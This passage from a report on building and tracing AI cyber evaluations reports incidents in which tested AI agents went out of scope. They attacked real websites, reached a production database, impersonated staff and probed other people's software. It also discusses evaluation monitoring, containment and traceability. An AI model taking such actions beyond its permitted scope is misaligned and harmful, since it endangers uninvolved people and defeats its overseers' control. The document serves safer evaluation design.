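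For people who generate tests automatically, the most worrying cause of agents going out of scope is a faulty item. In a number of runs, a mistake in the instructions led the agent to believe that it couldn't solve the challenge without going beyond the intended scope. AISI thinks that nearly impossible tasks push models towards more transgressive solutions, although some agents also went out of scope when the instructions were correct. Unsolvable items used to make only the scores inaccurate. When a capable agent has open internet access, such items can also put strangers at risk, and a generator can produce hundreds of them.

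AISI paused its highest-risk cyber evaluations after the incident. On October 1, it announced in *Building a more secure environment for evaluating dangerous capabilities* (2026) that it had made the three changes it had promised and could resume most of its evaluations. It had tightened controls on internet access, begun monitoring evaluations as they run, and reassessed how it designs evaluations and their environments. The incident report had also promised extra checks that each task is correctly specified and solvable by the intended route.

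AISI had not told the agents to leave real people alone, because earlier models hadn't seemed to need that instruction. Adding one is sensible, but the institute concluded that containment shouldn't depend on a model choosing not to test it. Newer models don't necessarily behave better. On September 28, AISI reported that in simulations GPT-6 Astra attempted unsanctioned attacks through other people's software more often than earlier OpenAI models did.

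### A company name that turned out to be real

Irregular's *Addressing Recent Incidents* describes a failure that could easily recur in machine-written tests. Irregular's engineers built a scenario about a malicious employee at a medium-sized company with a made-up name. They normally check that such names are unused, but they missed a little-known website with the same name. The environment also had internet access by mistake. In a handful of runs, models attacked the real site, apparently taking it for part of the exercise, and in some cases reached a production database.

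According to ComplexDiscovery, Irregular ran the environments behind separate disclosures by Anthropic and Meta and an incident involving OpenAI. Irregular attributes the public disclosures about its environments to the same underlying issue. One flawed scenario can therefore affect several developers at once, and a flawed scenario generator could too.

When a writer model invents the companies in a set of tests, it becomes much more likely that one of their names will match a real site. If each invented name has a one in 1,000 chance of a match, a set with 1,000 companies has about a 63% chance of containing at least one. Irregular recommends checking names again before every run, because people constantly register new sites. Evaluators can avoid the problem by using one of the few endings, such as ".test", that internet standards reserve so that nobody can register names under them, but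 a target model may detect from the ending that it is in a test.

Tests that don't involve hacking also need this care. Epoch AI's *AI agents attempted exploits on our website* reports three events in October 2026 in which agents probed its site and impersonated its staff. The agents were in an alignment evaluation involving another company, Trajectory Labs, and accessed no private data. A volunteer's post in Transluce's *Incident Investigations* that month describes agents trying to get around websites' restrictions during public benchmark runs, apparently without success.

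### Questions to ask before a task runs

The Australian Signals Directorate's *Securing AI testing environments* (November 2026) advises testers to write a threat model for the agent itself, covering how it could misuse its tools, permissions and network access. It also warns against relying only on prompts or a model's built-in safeguards. This advice and the incidents suggest that every generated task should have to pass a review.

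| Question | Why it matters |
|---|---|
| Can an agent solve the task within its rules, and do the instructions make that clear? | AISI's faulty instructions implied that it couldn't |
| Are all the companies, people and sites still fictional today? | Irregular's company name matched a real site |
| Does the task need the internet, or would local copies do? | AISI's agents had open access so that they could download tools |
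| If the agent ignores its instructions, what can it reach? | AISI's agents reached real people |
| Can anything left over from one run reach another? | Later agents used what an earlier one had left |
| Will somebody notice a problem during the run, and have they practised stopping it? | AISI's alert came three days after the behaviour began |
| Do the agent's passwords and keys expire quickly? | The Australian guidance recommends credentials that testers can revoke quickly |
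| Who may see the task, its solution and the record of the run? | A successful run may contain a working method |

Local copies are often enough, as with the laboratory manual in ABC-Bench.

Monitoring is difficult because the agent is supposed to attack something. Irregular found that existing tools flag most of a model's legitimate actions as suspicious. Generated tests make monitoring easier because the program that builds the network has a record of every address in it. The program can give the monitor a list of permitted targets for each task, and the monitor can block everything else.

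A program can check names, addresses and expiry dates for every task, and tasks that share an environment can share much of the review. A person should answer the other questions, because a writer model is likely to approve a task it has misinterpreted. Trial runs are a poor substitute for this review because they can easily miss rare faults. Irregular's incidents occurred in fewer than one in 10,000 advanced simulations, usually after hundreds of turns, and 100 trial runs would have about a 1% chance of exposing a fault that rare.

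## Tracing tests to threats, and results back to the threat model

After a generated task passes its safety review, evaluators run the target model on it and get a result, such as six successes in 20 attempts. They can learn about the danger from this result only if they know which part of the threat model the task tests and how success there affects the rest of the attack. Requirements engineers have spent decades trying to keep track of similar connections, a problem they call traceability.

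### Why traceability fails in practice

In *An Analysis of the Requirements Traceability Problem* (1994), Gotel and Finkelstein defined requirements traceability as "the ability to describe and follow the life of a requirement", both forwards from its origins and back to them. They spent a year studying why companies did this badly, reviewing more than 100 tools and questioning or observing more than 100 practitioners. The practitioners disagreed about what traceability was and why it was failing, so no single tool could have satisfied them all.

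A requirement emerges from interviews and meetings, enters the specification, and is then turned into code and tests by engineers. The tools of the time mostly recorded the links to code and tests, but most of the problems that practitioners blamed on poor traceability came from missing links to a requirement's origins. People who wanted to change a requirement often had to reconstruct why it was there. Mucha, Kaufmann and Riehle (2024) reviewed 77 articles on links to origins, published between 1992 and 2022, and found that these links had still received much less research than links to code and tests.

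The causes were mostly social. Recording where a requirement came from is extra work for the people who write it, but someone else benefits, perhaps years later. Managers treated it as optional, and interest faded once everyone had signed off on the specification. People who needed to know something usually asked a colleague.

Threat models have the same weakness. In the one for the data theft, the group has three months and $10,000. If nobody recorded why, a later evaluator can't tell whether "three months" came from past cases or was a guess, and so can't tell whether new evidence should change it.

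Generating tests automatically solves the easier half of the problem, because a program that derives a test from step B can also record that link. Gotel and Finkelstein expected much the same from formal methods that turn a specification into software automatically. The links to code would mostly be handled, but the specification's origins would still be missing. A language model might make the problem of missing origins worse, because when asked where "three months" came from, it can easily invent a plausible reason, which would be less useful than a blank.

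### Links in both directions

Aviation software has some of the strictest rules on traceability. According to *Explicate ’78* (Holloway and Graydon, 2018), the guidance series began in 1982, and regulators recognised the current version, DO-178C, in 2013. Jama Software's *What Is DO-178C?* says the previous version introduced two-way traceability.

NASA's *SWE-052*, a rule for the agency's own software, explains why tracing in both directions matters. Tracing forwards from requirements to tests reveals any requirement without a test, and tracing backwards reveals any test without a requirement. NASA calls an element with no source an "orphan". The team discusses whether it is necessary and, if so, adds the missing requirement.

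DO-178C has a similar rule for requirements that developers add themselves. According to the FAA's *DO-178B/C Differences Tool* (2014), developers must give a reason for each one and send it to the people responsible for the whole system, including its safety assessment. A writer model adds this kind of requirement when it gives the attackers an ordinary employee's login. Evaluators could adopt the same rule by sending every such detail, with a reason, to the people who wrote the threat model.

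NASA recommends keeping the links in a table, starting it at the beginning of the project, and making one person responsible for it, since maintaining it takes a lot of work. Each requirement should appear once, with its source. On NASA's Orbital Space Plane project, the contractors' tables didn't fully explain the reasons for the requirements, which hampered reviews.

### Following one change through the table

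The table below lists the tests for the data theft. Tests 1 to 4 each cover one step, test 5 covers the route A-B-D, and test 6 covers A-C-D. The last column shows what has to happen when the authors add E, a new way to gain wider access.

| Part of the threat model | Where it came from | Tests | After the authors add E |
|---|---|---|---|
| A: get into the network | Reports of past thefts | 1, 5, 6 | Keep test 1 |
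| B: one way to gain wider access | A security tester | 2, 5 | Block E in both tests and rerun them |
| C: another way | The same tester | 3, 6 | Block E in both tests and rerun them |
| D: take the data out unnoticed | Reports of past thefts | 4, 5, 6 | Check that test 4 suits a group that used E |
| E: a third way | A run of test 5 | None | Write a test of E and one of the route A-E-D |
| No matching part | None | 7 | Decide whether it belongs |

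In test 7, the target model has to trick an employee into revealing a password. The writer model added this method, and the threat model doesn't mention it, so the test is an orphan. The authors should either add the method to the threat model as a way of doing A or delete the test.

E came from a run of test 5 in which method C was blocked and the target model gained wider access by an unlisted method. The authors agreed that the group could use it too. The table now has a step without a test, so step coverage falls from 100% to 80%, although nobody has deleted anything.

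The change also affects B and C, even though their wording is the same. The target model can pass a test of B by using E unless the tester blocks E too. Some earlier passes may have happened this way, so somebody should check the records of those runs. Test 4 may need a second version, because it already starts the target model with wider access, and E might leave different traces in the network than B does.

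Ackerman and colleagues designed their biothreat hierarchy so that evaluators can trace each prompt back to a task and revise only the affected tasks or elements if a pathway changes. That should work well for separate questions. Tests that share a simulated network depend on each other more, so a small change can affect more of them.

Changes to a test can also affect the threat model. DO-178C requires developers to assess whether a software change affects the requirements for the whole system, and to report back to the people responsible for those requirements. Similarly, if a tester doubles an item's time limit to make it solvable, the test may now represent an attacker with six months instead of three, and the tester should tell the people who wrote the threat model. The table should also record which version of the threat model each test came from, because evaluators will have to replace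 tests often as AI models become too capable for them.

An evaluator who lacks the resources to maintain every link can follow NASA's advice for small projects and put the most effort into the most important requirements, which are A and D in this example.

### Checking the links

A table like this is only as reliable as the labels on the tests. If a writer model misses the word "unnoticed" in step D, it will write a test of copying files and label it D. Because the test and its label come from the same misreading, the label is no evidence that the test measures step D, though it is useful for finding the test later. Asking the same model to confirm the label adds very little evidence.

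A blind check gives better evidence. Independent readers get each item, its reference solution and the list of steps, but not the label or any file names that hint at it. They choose the step that the item tests, or "none of these". They need the solution because an item can be worded as a test of a step that its solution doesn't require, as with the hacking challenge that was really a maze.

Here are invented results for one reader and 100 items, 25 for each step.

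| Writer model's label | Reader says A | B | C | D | None of these |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 23 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 2 |
| B | 0 | 12 | 11 | 0 | 2 |
| C | 0 | 4 | 20 | 0 | 1 |
| D | 0 | 0 | 0 | 12 | 13 |

The reader agrees with 67 of the 100 labels, but some of those matches could be luck. Cohen's kappa corrects for this:

κ = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement)

The chance agreement is each step's share of the labels times its share of the reader's answers, summed over the steps, which gives 0.25 × (0.23 + 0.16 + 0.31 + 0.12) = 0.205. Kappa is then (0.67 − 0.205) / 0.795, or about 0.58. The correction matters most when one step has most of the items. If 90% of the labels are A, a reader who ignores the items and answers A 90% of the time and B otherwise can match up to 82% of the labels by luck.

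The individual cells are more useful than the total. The reader often confuses B with C, which matters little if the evaluators only want to know whether the target model can gain wider access. Merging B and C raises kappa to 0.73. The problem with D is more serious because the reader thinks 13 of its 25 items test none of the steps, probably because nobody is monitoring the simulated network. If the reader is right, a low score on D rests on only 12 relevant items.

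A language model can be one of the readers, but evaluators should first test it on items whose step they already know, such as those that experts wrote for a particular branch. They should measure both the share of its proposed links that are correct and the share of the true links that it finds. A model that linked every item to every step would find all the true links, but most of its proposed links would be wrong.

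Agreement between several models isn't enough either. Jin and colleagues make this point about graders and treat validation by human experts as a separate requirement. Their model grader ranked responses in roughly the same order as the experts but scored them much too high. Some of the readers in a blind check should therefore be experts.

Readers can only judge what an item seems to test, so evaluators should also run an experiment where they can. For an item labelled D, they could write a script that copies all the records at once without trying to hide. If the script passes, the item doesn't test whether anyone would notice the copying. For an item labelled B, they could remove the flaw that B depends on and check that the reference solution fails.

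### From single steps to the whole attack

If the links are sound, evaluators can work back from the test results to the threat. Suppose the target model succeeds at A 60% of the time, B 30%, C 20% and D 50%. If the steps are independent and the group can try both B and C, it gains wider access 44% of the time (1 − 0.7 × 0.8), and the whole attack works about 13% of the time (0.6 × 0.44 × 0.5).

If we don't assume independence, the same four rates are compatible with anything from 0% to 50%. To see why, suppose there are 100 companies' networks, and each step either always works or never works on a given one.

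| | A works on | B works on | C works on | D works on | Whole attack works on |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Worst case for the attackers | 1–60 | 1–30 | 31–50 | 51–100 | None |
| Best case for the attackers | 1–60 | 1–30 | 31–50 | 1–50 | 1–50 |

Both rows use the same success rate for each step. A badly maintained network is probably easier to attack at every step, which would raise the true figure above 13%. A step that alerts the defenders would lower it. Invalid test items distort the step rates before anyone combines them.

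Evaluators therefore also need some tests of the whole attack. These cover what tests of single steps leave out, such as working out what to do next, dealing with the consequences of an earlier mistake, and keeping enough budget for the final step. Comparing the two kinds of test can also show where a problem lies. The figures below are for 100 invented runs.

| Stage reached | Runs predicted from the step tests | Runs observed |
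|---|---|---|
| Inside the network | 60 | 58 |
| Wider access | 26 | 25 |
| Data taken out | 13 | 3 |

The model took the data out in only 3 of the 25 runs that reached step D, or 12%, compared with 50% when it started there. Something about how it arrives at D makes the step harder. For example, it may have left log entries that alerted the security team. If it had instead succeeded in 30 of the 100 runs, the evaluators would need to check whether the successes clustered on a few weak networks or whether the model had found a route that isn't in the attack tree.

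Tests of the whole attack can't replace tests of its steps, partly because success may be rare. If the true success rate is 13%, evaluators need 22 runs for a 95% chance of seeing at least one success.

Liu and colleagues recommend choosing tasks that match the steps on a path to harm, so that the results together give an estimate for the whole path. The three tasks in ABC-Bench each match a step towards obtaining a hazardous DNA sequence, although the researchers acknowledge that the tasks don't cover every step. Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview scored 0.94, 0.78 and 1.00 on them. The product of these scores, 0.73, isn't a probability, because the scores include partial credit. It also counts the skill of designing fragments twice, because evading the screening of DNA orders already involves it.

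Adding up the answers can mislead too. Ackerman and colleagues imagine two models that answer 40 and 50 out of 100 biosecurity questions correctly. Suppose the questions form ten groups of ten, each measuring a different aspect of the risk, such as accuracy, novelty, potential damage or uplift. The first model gets four right in every group. The second gets everything right in five groups, which measure accuracy and novelty, and nothing right in those that measure damage and uplift. The second model has the higher total, but it isn't obvious which is the greater risk.

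The example is more striking if the ten groups are all necessary steps of an attack. A model that succeeds 40% of the time at each step would almost never complete all ten in one attempt (0.4¹⁰ ≈ 0.0001). But if the attackers can tell when a step has failed and can try each step up to ten times, with a fresh 40% chance each time, they would complete the whole attack about 94% of the time. The other model would still fail, because no number of attempts gets it past the five steps it can't do. But it would be more useful than the first model to experts who can already do those five steps themselves, so the ranking of the two models depends on the actor's skill and time.

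Developers have found it hard to combine separate skills into a threshold. Duvenaud (2024), in *Connecting Capability Evals to Danger Thresholds*, describes working with a team at Anthropic that considered treating hacking as a concern only if a model had certain levels of hacking, planning and social engineering ability. Combining these "became really a big mess", and the team felt it couldn't defend the result. An attack tree helps by specifying how the steps combine, but people still have to decide what likelihood of an attack is unacceptable.

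### What to publish beside a result

Readers outside the company can't follow these links unless the developer publishes them. McCaslin and colleagues published the reporting standard STREAM in August 2025 after consulting 23 experts from governments, companies, universities and civil society. Under STREAM, developers should explain which capability and threat model each evaluation is relevant to, and give an example item with a response. If a language model graded the answers, they should also report whether anyone compared its grades with those of people or other automated graders.

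Under STREAM, developers should also explain how the evidence supports their overall conclusion, say what would prove it wrong, and describe any notable disagreements about it. They should report how much time they allowed for interpreting the results before releasing the model. If publishing a detail would be dangerous, McCaslin and colleagues suggest that developers give it to an independent third party, such as a government institute, and publish a statement from that party.

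The standard measures the quality of the reporting, not of the evaluation, so a developer could meet it in full by clearly describing tests that don't measure what they are labeled as measuring. For machine-written tests, developers should therefore also publish the number of valid items for each step, the agreement in the blind check, and the results of any tests of the whole attack. If the names of the steps are too sensitive to publish, developers can number the steps instead.

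### Do capability scores show risk?

Even a well-traced score measures only what a model can do. Lukošiūtė and Swanda (2025), in *LLM Cyber Evaluations Don't Capture Real-World Risk*, argue that many researchers treat success on a hacking benchmark as direct evidence of risk. They write that evaluators also need to estimate how often attackers would use the capability and how much harm would follow. Attackers are more likely to adopt a tool if it cuts costs, lets them attack more victims at once, requires little skill or helps them avoid defences.

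Their main example is phishing, in which criminals send deceptive emails to steal passwords or money. The FBI's complaint centre saw no notable increase in reported phishing in 2023, even though ChatGPT had come out in late 2022 and language models write such emails well. Another group's count fell suddenly that March, which the group attributed to the closure of a service that gave away website names. Writing the emails may never have been the bottleneck. Some scammers may even want clumsy emails, since only the most gullible people reply to them. If so, tests of fluent writing measured the wrong skill. Lukošiūtė and Swanda acknowledge that attackers might instead have been slow to adopt the technology.

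Similarly, in biology, *Frontier AI Risk Management Framework in Practice* (2025) notes that GPT-4 answered 60–75% of the questions in the Weapons of Mass Destruction Proxy benchmark correctly, while earlier studies found that a range of models gave people no significant uplift over the internet alone. This is a good reason not to treat a benchmark score as a measure of uplift. The uplift studies are weak evidence that today's models are safe, because they date from 2024 or earlier, and a study with too few participants can miss a real effect.

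The evidence about attackers has also changed since Lukošiūtė and Swanda wrote. *Toward Risk Thresholds for AI-Enabled Cyber Threats* (Jackson, Raman and colleagues, 2026) cites two cases that Anthropic investigated in 2025. In one, a criminal with limited technical skill used an AI coding agent to extort data from 17 organisations in a month. In the other, a Chinese state-sponsored group had AI carry out 80–90% of the tactical work in a spying campaign. These cases make it much harder to argue that attackers don't use these capabilities, though a score alone still isn't a risk estimate.

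Jackson and colleagues partly agree, finding that many thresholds rely only on capability benchmarks or narrow scenarios, and that companies' thresholds typically lack a basis in specific threat models. Meta's thresholds are an exception in form, because they start from an outcome, such as the automated takeover of a well-protected company network, and link it to a scenario and then to the capabilities required. In that example, the link to capabilities seems weak, because the required capability is solving complex hacking challenges at a professional's level, and AISI moved away from public challenges partly because they were unrealistic.

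Jackson and colleagues propose using Bayesian networks, which are diagrams of uncertain quantities with arrows showing which influence which. Each quantity's probability depends on the quantities pointing to it, so evaluators can combine test results with data on attackers and defences, and update their estimates when new evidence arrives. The researchers illustrate the approach with phishing and don't propose a single definitive threshold.

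In the data theft example, an evaluator could add a variable for whether the company monitors its network, with arrows to B, C and D. Suppose half of the companies do. In the invented figures below, each step has the same average success rate as before, and the steps are independent within each column.

| | Monitored | Not monitored | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 60% | 60% | 60% |
| B | 15% | 45% | 30% |
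| C | 10% | 30% | 20% |
| D | 20% | 80% | 50% |
| Whole attack | 3% | 30% | 16% |

The average is now 16% instead of 13%, because the steps tend to succeed on the same networks. Someone still has to supply the probabilities, and experts will have to guess where there is no data. But varying the guesses shows which one matters most. If 80% of companies monitor their networks instead of 50%, the estimate for the whole attack falls to 8%. The word "unnoticed" in step D doesn't specify whether anyone is watching, so the threat model now needs another field for the share of mid-sized companies that monitor their networks.
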